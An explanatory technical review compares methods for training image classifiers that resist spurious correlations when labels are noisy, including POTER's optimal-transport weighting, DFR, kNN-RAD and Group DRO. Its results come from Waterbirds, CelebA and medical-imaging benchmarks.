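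### GSR with up to 40% of the labels flipped

Qiao and colleagues tested GSR by flipping up to 40% of the held-out labels while keeping the trusted set clean. In their plot, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. On Waterbirds, the weights moved towards zero overall, and almost all mislabeled minority images ended up with weights close to zero.

Loss-based filters keep mislabeled minority images because their wrong labels match the background. GSR uses the trusted minority images to detect the harm these mislabeled images cause, and removes them. There were few such images, however. A random tenth of the Waterbirds training set contains about 24 minority images, so at 40% noise only about ten would have wrong labels.

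The test is also easier than it looks. The features came from the other 90% of the training set, where nobody flipped any labels. On Waterbirds, the target set has about 600 images, more than the 479 held-out images it is used to weight, and includes about 67 waterbirds on land, compared with about six in the held-out set.

DFR, the natural comparison, also reaches 92.9% on Waterbirds with clean labels. It never refits on the held-out images, so flipping their labels could hardly affect it. The experiment therefore shows that GSR learns to ignore wrong labels, but not that the noisy images helped. There is some evidence that training images can help when their labels are clean. On MetaShift, where cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, GSR reached 78.2% and DFR 71.4%, though GSR's results varied by four points between runs. On CelebA, GSR was about a point behind DFR.

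### Optimal transport and its prices

POTER (Potentials from Optimal Transport for Empirical Reweighting), which Jo and colleagues introduced in October 2026, also weights training images. It computes the weights once, before training, without using a classifier's losses or errors.

Optimal transport is the problem of moving goods as cheaply as possible. Suppose that several warehouses hold goods and several shops need them, with total supply equal to total demand. Shipping one unit from warehouse i to shop j costs c(i, j). If a(i) is the supply at i, b(j) the demand at j, and π(i, j) the amount shipped between them, the task is to

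minimize Σ π(i, j) c(i, j),

such that the shipments from each warehouse add up to a(i) and those to each shop add up to b(j).

In POTER, each training image is a warehouse and each reference image is a shop. All warehouses hold equal amounts, as do all shops. The cost of shipping from a warehouse to a shop is the squared distance between the two images' features. These features come from a ResNet-50 that was pretrained on ImageNet and was never trained on the noisy labels.

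We can also state the problem in terms of prices. Suppose a shipping company offers to do the whole job, charging f(i) for each unit it collects at warehouse i and g(j) for each unit it delivers to shop j. The customer accepts only if, for every pair, f(i) + g(j) is no more than c(i, j), the cost of shipping a unit directly from i to j. By a classic theorem, the most the company can earn equals the cost of the cheapest shipping plan.

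The collection price f(i) is called the dual potential of training image i. Prices can be negative. Only the differences between them matter, because the company could add a constant to every collection price and subtract it from every delivery price. If a small amount of supply moved from image i to image k, the total cost would change by f(k) − f(i) per unit. An image has a high price when the training set contains a larger share of images like it than the reference does, or when it doesn't resemble anything in the reference.

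POTER solves a separate problem for each class, so it compares an image labeled "waterbird" only with reference waterbirds. Without this restriction, the plan could match a waterbird on a lake to a reference landbird on a lake, since the two images look similar. The waterbird would then get a low score even though the training set has many images like it. The restriction also exposes wrong labels, because the plan can't match a landbird labeled "waterbird" to the reference landbirds it resembles.

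POTER then turns the prices into weights w(i) that sum to one. It looks for weights that favor low prices without straying too far from the uniform weight 1/n, by minimizing

Σ w(i) f(i) + τ Σ w(i) log(n w(i)).

In the solution, w(i) is proportional to exp(−f(i)/τ). A small τ puts most of the weight on the images with the lowest f(i), and a large τ brings the weights close to those of ordinary training. POTER also rescales the weights so that each class has the same total, and caps the largest ones. It then trains one network as usual, sampling images with these weights as probabilities. Once the features are available, computing f(i) for all images takes less than a tenth of a second on Waterbirds and under five seconds on CelebA.

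### Three images labeled "waterbird"

As a simplified example, suppose 10% of the Waterbirds training labels are wrong. Of the images labeled "waterbird", about 69% are waterbirds on water, 26% are mislabeled landbirds on land, 4% are waterbirds on land and 1% are mislabeled landbirds on water. The reference set contains only waterbirds, half on land and half on water. Let the distance for moving an image to a reference image be 2 if the background differs, 3 if the bird type differs, 5 if both differ and 0 if neither does.

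Over 70% of the supply is on water, but only half of the demand is, so some waterbirds on water have to go to land references at a cost of 2. Delivery to a land reference is therefore worth 2 more than delivery to a water reference. If delivery to water costs nothing, then g = 2 on land and g = 0 on water. The price f of each training image is its lowest shipping cost minus the delivery price:

| Image labeled "waterbird" | Price f | Weight exp(−f/τ), with τ = 1 |
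|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 0 − 2 = −2 | 7.4 |
| Typical waterbird on water | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1.0 |
| Mislabeled landbird on land | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.37 |

The waterbird on land now counts about 20 times as much as the mislabeled landbird on land, although a background classifier would have the same loss on both. Only 13% of the forest images labeled "waterbird" show waterbirds, but after weighting, those images have 74% of the group's total weight.

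The result depends on how strongly the features separate landbirds from waterbirds. If a different bird had a cost of 1 instead of 3, the mislabeled landbird would have a price of −1 and a weight of 2.7. It would count more than a typical waterbird on water, and mislabeled landbirds would have 72% of the weight among the forest images. Jo and colleagues show a mislabeled landbird whose features are far from those of the reference waterbirds on land, so the separation on Waterbirds seems to be good enough. Features pretrained on ImageNet may separate hair colors less well, which would fit POTER's larger loss on CelebA, where 30% label noise lowers its score by 12 points, compared with fewer than six on Waterbirds.

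### Transport compared with plain distance

A simpler method would weight each training image by its distance to the nearest reference images. In the example, this would not help the minority group, because every waterbird image, whether on land or on water, has an identical image in the reference set and so would have a distance of zero. Transport separates the two groups because waterbirds on water make up a smaller share of the reference set than of the training set.

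Jo and colleagues tested this alternative on Waterbirds with clean labels. They kept the features, the reference set and the training procedure the same, and tuned the distance weights over a wider range of settings than POTER's. The average weight per image in each group, with 1 as the weight in ordinary training, was:

| | Distance weights | POTER |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.66 | 0.31 |
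| Landbirds on water | 1.24 | 6.32 |
| Waterbirds on land | 3.84 | 10.19 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 76.7% | 90.9% |

Multiplying these weights by the group sizes gives the effective makeup of each classifier's training data. In the original training set, the background predicts the class for 95% of the images. That share falls to 91% of the total weight with distance weights and to 64% with POTER's weights. Most of POTER's advantage on clean data therefore comes from transport rather than from the features or the reference set.

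### How good the reference has to be

On Waterbirds, POTER's worst-group accuracy was 91.1% with 25% of the reference images and 89.8% with 10%, so about 60 reference images are nearly as good as the full 599. But 60 trusted images may not be enough overall, because only the reference shrank. Jo and colleagues presumably still used all 1,199 annotated validation images to choose the settings and the final network.

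In another test, they flipped class labels in the reference, and worst-group accuracy fell to 87.9% at 10% noise, 85.7% at 20% and 82.5% at 30%. At 30% noise, about 60% of the reference images labeled "waterbird" actually showed landbirds, because the reference contains many more landbirds than waterbirds. POTER probably still works because the other 40% show waterbirds on land, which make up only 5% of the waterbirds in the training set. The training images that resemble them still get low prices.

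A 10% error rate is realistic even for a reference labeled by majority vote. But this test of POTER used clean training labels, so it doesn't show what happens when both the reference and the training set have wrong labels, as they would if the same people had labeled both.

POTER can also use features from other networks. Features from a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds itself gave 91.0%, and features from SigLIP 2, a newer model pretrained on images and text, gave 87.9%. Both results are also for clean labels. If the ResNet-50 had been trained on noisy labels, the features of memorized images could be close to those of the wrong reference images, which is the same problem that weakens neighbor votes.

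Another variant used no group annotations. It took the whole validation set as the reference and chose settings by average validation accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.3%. Jo and colleagues say this probably works because the Waterbirds validation set is fairly balanced. But in CelebA, men make up only 6.0% of the blond people in the validation set and 5.7% of those in the training set, so a reference built this way would give POTER almost nothing to correct.

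### Choosing a reference without knowing the noise

In their published POTER results, Jo and colleagues built the reference from minority images alone when the labels were clean or when only the minority groups had label noise. For symmetric noise, they used equal numbers of majority and minority images in each class, as in the example above. Someone with a real data set usually doesn't know which kind of noise it has.

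The simplified example suggests why the choice of reference could matter. At 10% symmetric noise, a balanced reference and one with only minority images give the same penalty differences. At 30%, mislabeled landbirds on land make up more than half of the images labeled "waterbird". That is more than the land half of a balanced reference can match, so their penalty rises. With τ = 1, mislabeled images then get about 1% of the weight in that class, compared with 27% under the minority-only reference. However, the penalty also rises for waterbirds on land, which end up with less weight per image than waterbirds on water.

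If only minority images have wrong labels, the two references again give the same differences in value in the example. A balanced reference therefore looks like the safer default. The variant without group annotations also supports this on Waterbirds, because the whole validation set is almost exactly such a reference, and the variant scored less than two points lower with clean labels. A user would need to know how a balanced reference does when the noise is concentrated in the minority groups, but Jo and colleagues don't report this.

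### Would the trusted set alone do as well?

Jo and colleagues leave DFR, POTER's strongest competitor, out of their noise experiments. They compare POTER with Group DRO, AFR and kNN-RAD, and with published figures for JTT and END. Their comparison on clean data includes DFR, but only the version that refits the last layer on training images, which reaches 90.2% on Waterbirds. The version that refits on the validation set reaches 92.9%, two points more than POTER, although it is two points behind on CelebA. Joshi and colleagues measured a slightly lower 90.6% for DFR on Waterbirds, and they also left it out of their label-noise test.

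Two baselines in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* help to fill the gap, because they use no training labels at all. One applies DFR to the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on the task. The other starts from the same network and trains all of its layers on the group-balanced validation set for ten passes. Noise in the training labels can't affect either one, so their results hold at any noise rate:

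| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| DFR, features trained on clean labels | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| DFR, ImageNet features only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Whole network trained on the trusted set only | 89.3% | 84.4% |

At 20% noise, POTER reaches 87.9% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA, slightly less than a network trained only on the trusted set. The gap widens at 30%. POTER does as well as this baseline only at 10% noise, where it matches it on Waterbirds and beats it by about three points on CelebA. The figures come from separate studies with different training settings, so differences of a point or two mean little. Even so, they are a reason to prefer the simpler method unless POTER is shown to do better. If the CelebA baseline balanced the groups in the same way as DFR, it used only 728 faces to do at least as well at 20% noise as POTER did with 162,770 noisily labeled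 faces.

DFR could do better still with features trained on noisy labels, because a network still learns something about the task from them. DFR can work well even when the original network is poor. In one case, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 24.1% to 88.0%. When Qiao and colleagues removed all minority images before training the features, ordinary training reached 32.6%, GSR 87.8% and DFR 89.1%.

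Label noise may damage features differently than a shortage of minority images does. But if DFR works badly with noisy features, a user can fall back on the ImageNet features, with which DFR scores about four points lower on Waterbirds than it does after clean training. On that data set, DFR would therefore probably match POTER at 10% noise and beat it at higher rates. Adding one row to the experiment by Jo and colleagues would test this prediction.

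The prediction depends on pretraining and on the large share of minority images in the Waterbirds validation set. When Joshi and colleagues trained the network from random starting weights, DFR reached 50.8% on Waterbirds. They also built a harder data set, SpuCoAnimals, from ImageNet photographs of birds and dogs, with only 25 validation images in each minority group. Without pretraining, DFR reached 42.6% on SpuCoAnimals, compared with 9.5% for ordinary training, but the DFR result varied by almost eight points between runs.

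Noisy training images are most likely to be worth using when the trusted set is very small. A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set would contain about 13 waterbirds on land, so DFR would have to fit 2,048 weights to about 52 balanced images. POTER could still use the thousands of correct labels in the training set, and its 89.8% with a tenth of the reference set is encouraging. A fair test would add noise to the training labels and shrink the whole trusted set, including the part used to select the settings.

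## Does it matter which images carry the wrong labels?

The location of wrong labels can matter far more than their number. Nearly all the experiments so far spread the wrong labels at random. With 30% of all Waterbirds training labels wrong (about 1,440 images), kNN-RAD, which repairs labels by a neighbor vote before retraining, reaches 68.9% worst-group accuracy. Jo and colleagues also flipped 30% of the labels in the two minority groups alone. This changed only 72 labels, but kNN-RAD did hardly better, reaching 72.6%.

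### How each kind of noise arises

Symmetric noise resembles slips that have nothing to do with the image, such as a misplaced click or a shifted row in a spreadsheet.

In class-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the true class. For example, annotators confuse cats with dogs more often than with airplanes. A table T describes this noise, where T(i, j) is the probability that an image of class i receives label j. A two-class problem has two error rates, one for each direction, and on Waterbirds the direction matters. If 10% of landbirds are labeled "waterbird", 350 landbirds on land join the 56 real waterbirds on land and make up 86% of that observed group. If 10% of waterbirds are labeled "landbird" instead, 106 waterbirds on water join the 184 real landbirds on water and make up 36% of that observed group. In each case, the other observed minority group contains no wrong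 labels.

Group-dependent noise has a separate rate η(g) for each group. Minority-concentrated noise is the special case with rate η in the minority groups and zero elsewhere. Annotators who can't identify a bird and judge by the background would produce this kind of noise. They would label nearly every bird correctly, because most birds appear where one expects them, but they would mislabel waterbirds in forests and landbirds on lakes. An automatic labeling model that relies on the background would make the same mistakes.

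A version of this problem arises in fair classification when labels are less reliable for some demographic groups than for others. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky address it by using a separate model for each group to find label errors.

With image-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the image. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a dark dog that loses contrast. The fur, snout and ears fade until only a silhouette is left, which could easily be mistaken for a black cat. Labelling images by their background also produces image-dependent noise, and there the detail that misleads the labeller is the shortcut itself.

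### A flipped minority label agrees with the shortcut

In a two-class task, a minority image has only one wrong label available, and it is the one that the shortcut predicts. A waterbird in a forest can only become a "landbird". If a share η of the minority labels flip, the share of training labels that the shortcut predicts rises from γ to

γ + (1 − γ)η.

On Waterbirds with η = 60%, it rises from 95% to 98%. Only 144 labels are wrong, 3% of the training set, but just 96 of the 240 minority images keep a correct label. The table compares this with 144 errors spread at random:

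| | No errors | 144 errors at random | 144 errors in the minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that the background predicts | 95% | 92% | 98% |
| Minority images with a correct label | 240 | 233 | 96 |
| Error set of a background classifier | 240 | 370 | 96 |
| Mislabeled share of that error set | 0% | 37% | 0% |
| Images that a core-feature classifier must memorize | 0 | 144 | 144 |
| Images that a background classifier must memorize | 240 | 370 | 96 |

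Random label errors add mislabeled images to the error set. If only minority images are mislabeled, the error set shrinks but contains no mislabeled images, because a network that relies on the background gives a forest waterbird mislabeled "landbird" the same low loss as a real landbird in a forest. A filter that deletes high-loss images would then keep all 144 mislabeled images and delete the 96 correctly labeled minority images, leaving a dataset in which the background predicts every label.

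The last two rows use Qiao and Low's memorization count. Mislabeled majority images cancel out of this count, so noise in only the minority groups reduces the core feature's advantage exactly as much as symmetric noise at the same rate. When 30% of all labels are wrong, the 72 errors in the minority groups therefore account for the entire loss of advantage, though the other 1,367 errors still cause harm in other ways.

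When more than 50% of the minority labels are flipped, a classifier that uses the background has fewer images to memorize than one that uses the bird. At 60%, the difference is 48 images. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the most likely label for a waterbird in a forest is now "landbird". In a two-class task, symmetric noise can't make the wrong label the most likely one at rates below 50% of the whole data set, whereas here an overall rate of 2.5% is enough.

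### Jo and colleagues' experiment

Jo and colleagues tested kNN-RAD and their own method POTER, which weights training images by how well they match trusted ones, with 10% to 60% of the minority labels flipped. On Waterbirds they corrupted both minority groups, and on CelebA only the blond men. All other training labels and the validation set kept their original labels. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, was:

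| Minority labels flipped | Waterbirds, wrong labels | kNN-RAD | POTER | CelebA, wrong labels | kNN-RAD | POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 88.1% | 90.0% | 139 | 79.4% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 48 | 77.5% | 89.0% | 277 | 76.9% | 88.0% |
| 30% | 72 | 72.6% | 86.4% | 416 | 73.3% | 87.6% |
| 40% | 96 | 52.9% | 84.8% | 555 | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 120 | 17.9% | 82.4% | 694 | 73.0% | 87.2% |
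| 60% | 144 | 7.5% | 78.3% | 832 | 63.7% | 84.8% |

On Waterbirds, kNN-RAD ends close to the 6.7% that Sagawa and colleagues measured for a briefly trained network that used little except the background. A total label error rate of 3% is enough to cause this, and Northcutt and colleagues estimated about the same average rate for widely used test sets. On CelebA, kNN-RAD loses 16 points between the lowest and highest noise rates, even though the 832 wrong labels are only 0.5% of the training set.

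POTER loses 12 points on Waterbirds and six on CelebA. It does better because a mislabeled minority image matches the reference poorly. For example, POTER compares a waterbird on land labeled "landbird" with trusted landbirds on water, which differ from it in both bird and background. With the simplified distances used earlier (2 for a different background, 3 for a different bird, and τ = 1), correctly labeled images would get more than 96% of the weight in both minority groups even at 60% noise. The remaining loss may come from having so few correct examples. Only about 22 waterbirds on land still have the right label, and a network can easily memorize 22 images.

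A network trained on the trusted images alone (89.3% on Waterbirds, 84.4% on CelebA) is again a strong alternative. POTER roughly matches it on Waterbirds up to 20% minority noise and falls behind at 30% and above. On CelebA, POTER is about three points ahead at 30% to 50% noise and level at 60%. These figures come from separate studies, so small differences mean little, but the noisy training images seem to help on CelebA.

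The clean validation set makes this test easier than the situation it imitates. Annotators who judge by the background would presumably mislabel the validation images too. If 60% of the minority labels in the Waterbirds validation set were flipped, the images labeled waterbirds on water would consist of 133 waterbirds and 280 landbirds. A flawless classifier would score 32% in that group, so choosing settings by worst-group validation accuracy could favor the wrong model.

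### Why a vote fails at 50%

A neighbor vote amplifies whichever label is more common nearby. If all of an image's neighbors belong to its own group, and that group has a noise rate below 50%, most votes are right and the repair removes errors. Above 50%, most votes are wrong and the repair adds errors. The expected share of wrong labels after one round is:

| Noise rate in the group | After a vote of 5 neighbors | After a vote of 25 neighbors |
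|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |

Consulting more neighbors compensates for a high noise rate under symmetric noise, but here it leaves more minority images mislabeled once the rate passes 50%. At 60%, a vote among 25 neighbors would leave only about 37 of the 240 minority images with a correct label. The background would then predict 99% of all labels, leaving almost no exceptions for RAD to emphasize.

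The threshold is at exactly 50% only if all neighbors come from the same group. Suppose a share a of a forest waterbird's neighbors are other waterbirds on land, a share b are waterbirds on water, and the rest are landbirds on land. The noise leaves both majority groups untouched, so a neighbor has the label "waterbird" with probability

a(1 − η) + b,

and the vote is usually right when this exceeds one half. With a = 0.8 and b = 0, the threshold drops to 37.5%. If at least half of the neighbors are waterbirds on water, the vote is usually right at any rate below 100%.

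This may explain why kNN-RAD loses 20 points on Waterbirds between 30% and 40% noise but does not collapse on CelebA even at 50%. A network trained to recognize hair color may place blond men near blond women, who outnumber them 16 to 1 and whose labels are correct. In Waterbirds, changing the background changes most of the picture, so the minority groups may be farther from the majority images of their own class. This explanation is a conjecture, because Jo and colleagues did not report which groups the neighbors came from.

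The separate models used in fair classification would have a similar limit. If most waterbirds in forest images are labeled "landbird", a model trained only on those images has no basis for flagging the labels as wrong.

### Minority noise could reverse the ranking of methods

Jo and colleagues tested only kNN-RAD and POTER under minority noise. They report results for Group DRO, AFR, JTT and END only under symmetric noise. The counts suggest that some methods that collapse under symmetric noise could do well under minority noise.

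JTT is the clearest example of why it matters which images are mislabeled. If its first network relies on the background, the only minority images in the error set are correctly labeled, and each counts w times while the mislabeled ones count once. Wrong labels then outweigh correct ones among the minority images only when η exceeds w / (1 + w), which is 98% for a weight of 51. Under symmetric noise, the same weight makes wrong labels outweigh correct ones in the majority groups at 2%. If the first network instead recognizes the birds, the error set would leave out the correctly labeled minority images and include the mislabeled ones, so the threshold for the minority images would also fall to 2%.

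Group DRO and group balancing should also benefit if the observed groups are defined by the given labels. At 60% noise, the observed group "waterbirds on land" would shrink to 22 images, but all of them would be waterbirds. Equal group weights would make each one count about 160 times as much as a landbird on land. The model could memorize these 22 images, since together they would carry a quarter of the total weight.

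END looks more vulnerable. It selects uncertain images without consulting their labels, so 60% of the minority images it copies would be mislabeled. The theorem guarantees that the selected set is no noisier than the rest of the data only if label flips are independent of the image's features, and minority noise violates that condition. For Deep Feature Reweighting, damaged features are again the only risk. No one has tested these predictions, and they may not hold for real networks, which rarely use the background alone.

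### Wrong group annotations

A group annotation can be wrong even when the class label is right. In CelebA, someone might mark a blond woman as a man. Stromberg and colleagues suspect that such mistakes are about as common as wrong class labels, because the same attribute in a data set often serves as a class in one task and as a shortcut in another. They studied these mistakes in the December 2024 paper that introduced RAD.

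Their theorem describes what happens when a share p of the annotations are wrong. Let m be the true share of minority images. The share that appears to belong to the minority groups is

m′ = (1 − p)m + p(1 − m).

Balancing by the observed groups gives half of the training weight to the apparent minority and half to the apparent majority. The true minority images then receive a share of

(1 − p)m / (2m′) + pm / (2(1 − m′)).

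With m = 5%, as in the Waterbirds training set, the formula gives:

| Wrong annotations | Weight on true minority images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% |

At 50% noise, the annotations carry no information, and the minority images have the same weight as in ordinary training. Stromberg and colleagues prove that worst-group accuracy falls steadily to the level of ordinary training as p rises to 50%, and that it falls in the same way for upweighting and downsampling. The proof covers a linear classifier with squared loss and unlimited data. It assumes that the four groups have the same symmetric spread around their centers, that the two minority groups are equally large, and that class and shortcut shift the features in unrelated directions.

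The experiments used last-layer retraining with correct class labels. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was:

| Wrong gender annotations | Group downsampling | Group upweighting | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.1% | 86.1% | 83.5% |
| 5% | 84.1% | 82.6% | 83.5% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| 15% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 83.5% |
| 20% | 78.8% | 78.7% | 83.5% |

RAD infers the minority images from a model's errors and never uses the training annotations, so wrong annotations don't change its result. Stromberg and colleagues report that RAD overtakes downsampling on CelebA when 5% of the annotations are wrong, but downsampling is still half a point ahead there, well within its variation between runs. The evidence for RAD is clearer at 20%. The exact crossover is uncertain because an appendix reports lower figures for downsampling, with 76.4% instead of 83.0% when 10% of the annotations are wrong.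 Averaging the classifier over ten random subsets, as Deep Feature Reweighting does, raised the 76.4% to only 79.2%.

Plain retraining reaches 44.3% on CelebA, so balancing keeps most of its benefit there even when 20% of the annotations are wrong. On MultiNLI, a text data set, both methods lose their whole benefit by the time 15% of the annotations are wrong, falling from about 74% to the 65% of plain retraining. Wrong annotations have no effect on Waterbirds, where the retraining images already have balanced backgrounds, as the theorem predicts for groups of equal size.

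Wrong gender annotations do less harm than wrong class labels because an image of a blond woman annotated as a man is still a correct example of blond hair. The image takes up weight meant for blond men, but the classifier doesn't learn anything false from it. At worst, the method performs as well as ordinary training, whereas wrong class labels can make it perform much worse than that.

The remedies for wrong group annotations and wrong class labels also conflict. Stromberg and colleagues recommend ignoring group annotations if there is any doubt about them. With correct class labels, this lowers performance by less than three points on CelebA. With wrong class labels, RAD, which trains without group annotations, is among the methods whose performance collapses. A project with both problems can't simply follow this advice, and even RAD needs a small set of images with correct group annotations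 to choose its settings.

### Wrong labels that fit the image

Low-loss filters rely on wrong labels being harder for a network to fit than correct ones. Image-dependent noise can make this untrue even without a shortcut. Islam and colleagues created such noise by degrading CIFAR-10 images with blur, pixel noise, fog and similar effects, then having four networks classify them. For each image, they used the prediction of one randomly chosen network as the training label. They compared this noise with an older benchmark in which poorly trained networks label the original images.

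At noise rates up to about 20%, the two kinds of noise gave similar results, and Co-teaching, one of the low-loss filters, beat ordinary training. The results diverged at around 50%. The table gives accuracy on clean test images after training on undegraded images with the noisy labels:

| Source of the wrong labels | Noise rate | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
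| Poorly trained networks | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Pixel noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Low contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |

Performance hardly changes with ordinary training but drops by more than 20 points with Co-teaching. The DivideMix results are weaker evidence. DivideMix trails ordinary training by more than ten points even at 10% noise, so its settings may not have suited the experiment.

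The errors caused by degraded images concentrate on a few classes. Pixel noise makes many objects look like frogs to the networks, and only 24% of the images labeled "frog" show one. A network trained on these labels can learn the wrong pattern for "frog" and treat real frogs as exceptions. Islam and colleagues also argue that a wrong label often fits the degraded image, which lowers the loss on that image. For pixel noise, this can't be the main cause of Co-teaching's low accuracy, which is about the same when it is trained on the original images (44.9%) as on the degraded ones (44.7%). For low contrast, it probably contributes, since accuracy drops from 42.8% to 22.1% when the training images are degraded too.

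Mislabeled minority images in Waterbirds are also hard to detect because their loss is low, but the loss is low for a different reason and the overall noise rate is far lower. The CIFAR-10 experiment has no planted shortcut and no reported worst-group accuracy, so it can't show how label noise and spurious correlations interact.

### Medical images

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou et al., 2025) compared ten methods for learning from noisy labels on seven medical data sets, including chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. It tested symmetric noise, image-dependent noise and the errors already present in clinical labels. The methods lost considerable accuracy at high noise rates and on clinical errors. Class imbalance also affected the methods that select images by loss, so Ma and colleagues propose a separate selection threshold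 for each class and softer labels early in training. They report gains on the clinical data.

Their image-dependent noise would not reproduce the errors of annotators who judge by the background. For each image, they draw a random probability of error around the chosen noise rate. If an error occurs, a trained classifier selects the most plausible wrong class. The image therefore affects which wrong class is chosen but not the chance of an error. With two classes there is only one wrong label, so on a task like Waterbirds this method would amount to symmetric noise.

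The benchmark measures overall accuracy. For selection methods, it also measures how many of the selected labels are correct and how many of the correct labels are selected. None of these measures would show whether a network relies on a shortcut.

Work on medical shortcuts has the opposite gap. In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured worst-group accuracy for diagnosing a collapsed lung on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. The shortcut is whether a medical device, such as a tube, is present, and about 98% of the training images in each class have the usual value for that class. A simple classifier on pretrained features reached 35.6% in the worst group. Weighting the groups equally raised this to 71.0%, and their own method, which makes the features of images that differ only in the shortcut more similar, reached 73.0%.

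Nadir and colleagues had to predict the device annotations from a few examples chosen by experts, so some are presumably wrong. With only 2% minority images, the formula for wrong annotations shows that 5% errors would leave the minority with 14% of the weight instead of 50%. Nadir and colleagues add no wrong class labels, but they use CheXpert, one of the data sets that Ma and colleagues chose for its naturally noisy labels. One study uses these X-rays to test shortcuts and the other to test label noise, but neither measures whether the wrong diagnoses fall mainly on patients for whom the device is a misleading cue.

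## Which methods keep working as noise rises, and how far can the comparisons be trusted?

Symmetric noise is the best basis for ranking the methods, because experiments with minority-concentrated noise cover only two of them. The widest comparison is the one that Jo and colleagues published in October 2026. Worst-group accuracy, in percent, was:

| | Waterbirds, 0% noise | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA, 0% noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
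|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 | 80.9 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 58.8 |
| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 77.8 |
| kNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 70.2 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

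POTER, which weights training images by how well they match trusted ones, scores highest on Waterbirds at every noisy setting. END, which copies images that a first model is uncertain about, starts eight points lower but loses only one point between clean labels and 30% noise, while POTER loses almost six.

On CelebA, POTER declines faster than END as noise rises, and its lead shrinks from eight points at 10% noise to two at 20% and 0.4 at 30%. If both trends continued, END would pull ahead at slightly higher noise. On Waterbirds, POTER's lead shrinks more slowly, from 5.2 points at 10% noise to 3.5 at 30%.

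By 30% noise, the other four methods all lose at least 22 points on Waterbirds and 13 on CelebA. At low noise, a method's score with clean labels matters more than how fast that score falls as noise rises. END has the lowest score of the six on Waterbirds with clean labels. On CelebA, it is level with kNN-RAD at 10% noise, but kNN-RAD declines much faster after that.

Some of the averages come from very uneven runs. JTT averages 24.5% on CelebA with a spread of 36 points, which one run near 66% and two near 4% would produce. AFR's results on Waterbirds vary by about six points at 20% noise, so its apparent improvement from 10% to 20% noise is uncertain.

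### Who ran which method

Jo and colleagues, who developed POTER, also ran Group DRO, AFR and kNN-RAD themselves, three times at each noise rate. Because END's code isn't public, they copied the results for END and JTT from the 2022 paper by Oh and colleagues. The results for POTER and END, the two strongest methods at high noise, therefore come from different laboratories.

Jo and colleagues may not have tuned the methods equally. For the competing methods, they followed the settings in the original papers, most of which were designed for clean labels. For POTER, they searched eight combinations of two settings on each of these data sets and changed the makeup of the reference set to suit symmetric noise.

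The clean-label column may also mix published figures with new runs. Group DRO's clean scores match those in the paper's main benchmark table, down to the spread between runs, and that table uses published figures wherever they exist. If 90.6% is a published figure and 72.9% a new run, the 18-point drop combines the effect of noise with a change of implementation. AFR's results on Waterbirds give an idea of how large such a change can be. The main table lists 90.4%, but Jo and colleagues got only 88.3% when they ran AFR for the noise experiment.

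Jo and colleagues didn't run ordinary training with noisy labels, so the table doesn't show which methods still help. Oh and colleagues did, and measured 62.9% on Waterbirds at 30% noise. Compared with that baseline, Group DRO, AFR and JTT do worse at this noise rate, and kNN-RAD does six points better. But the baseline is uncertain by about six points, since ordinary training with clean labels scored 68.7% in the 2022 experiments and 62.6% in the figures that Jo and colleagues cite. A noise-robust loss is a slightly stronger baseline, scoring between 65% and 68% on Waterbirds at every noise rate.

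The omission of SSA also affects the ranking. SSA predicts the groups using annotated validation images and then applies Group DRO, and it appears in the same 2022 results as END and JTT. On Waterbirds, its 87.2% at 10% noise would put it second in the table, behind POTER, and its 74.7% at 30% noise would put it third. Jo and colleagues left it out of the noise comparison, arguing that Group DRO's decline points to a weakness that SSA shares.

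The measurements don't fit that argument well. SSA beats Group DRO by 14 to 26 points on Waterbirds under noise and by 7 to 8 on CelebA. SSA has to guess the groups, so it should not do so much better than Group DRO, which is given them. Either the two laboratories' implementations differ considerably, or the annotations given to Group DRO were less useful than they sound.

### Group DRO at 10% noise: 72.9% or 61.9%

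Qiao and Low also ran Group DRO on Waterbirds with 10% noise, and their result was 61.9%, eleven points lower than the one in the table. The main experiments differ in several ways that could produce such a gap:

| | Labels with noise | Did the first or only network train on them? | Groups given to the training algorithm | Data for choosing settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | all training labels | yes | none for END and JTT | group-annotated validation set, noise unclear |
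| Qiao and Low | all training labels | yes | true groups, or two mixed subsets | images from the test distribution |
| Stromberg and colleagues | half of the validation set | no | clean annotations, for two baselines only | the other half, clean |
| Jo and colleagues | all training labels | yes | unclear for Group DRO | clean, group-annotated validation set |

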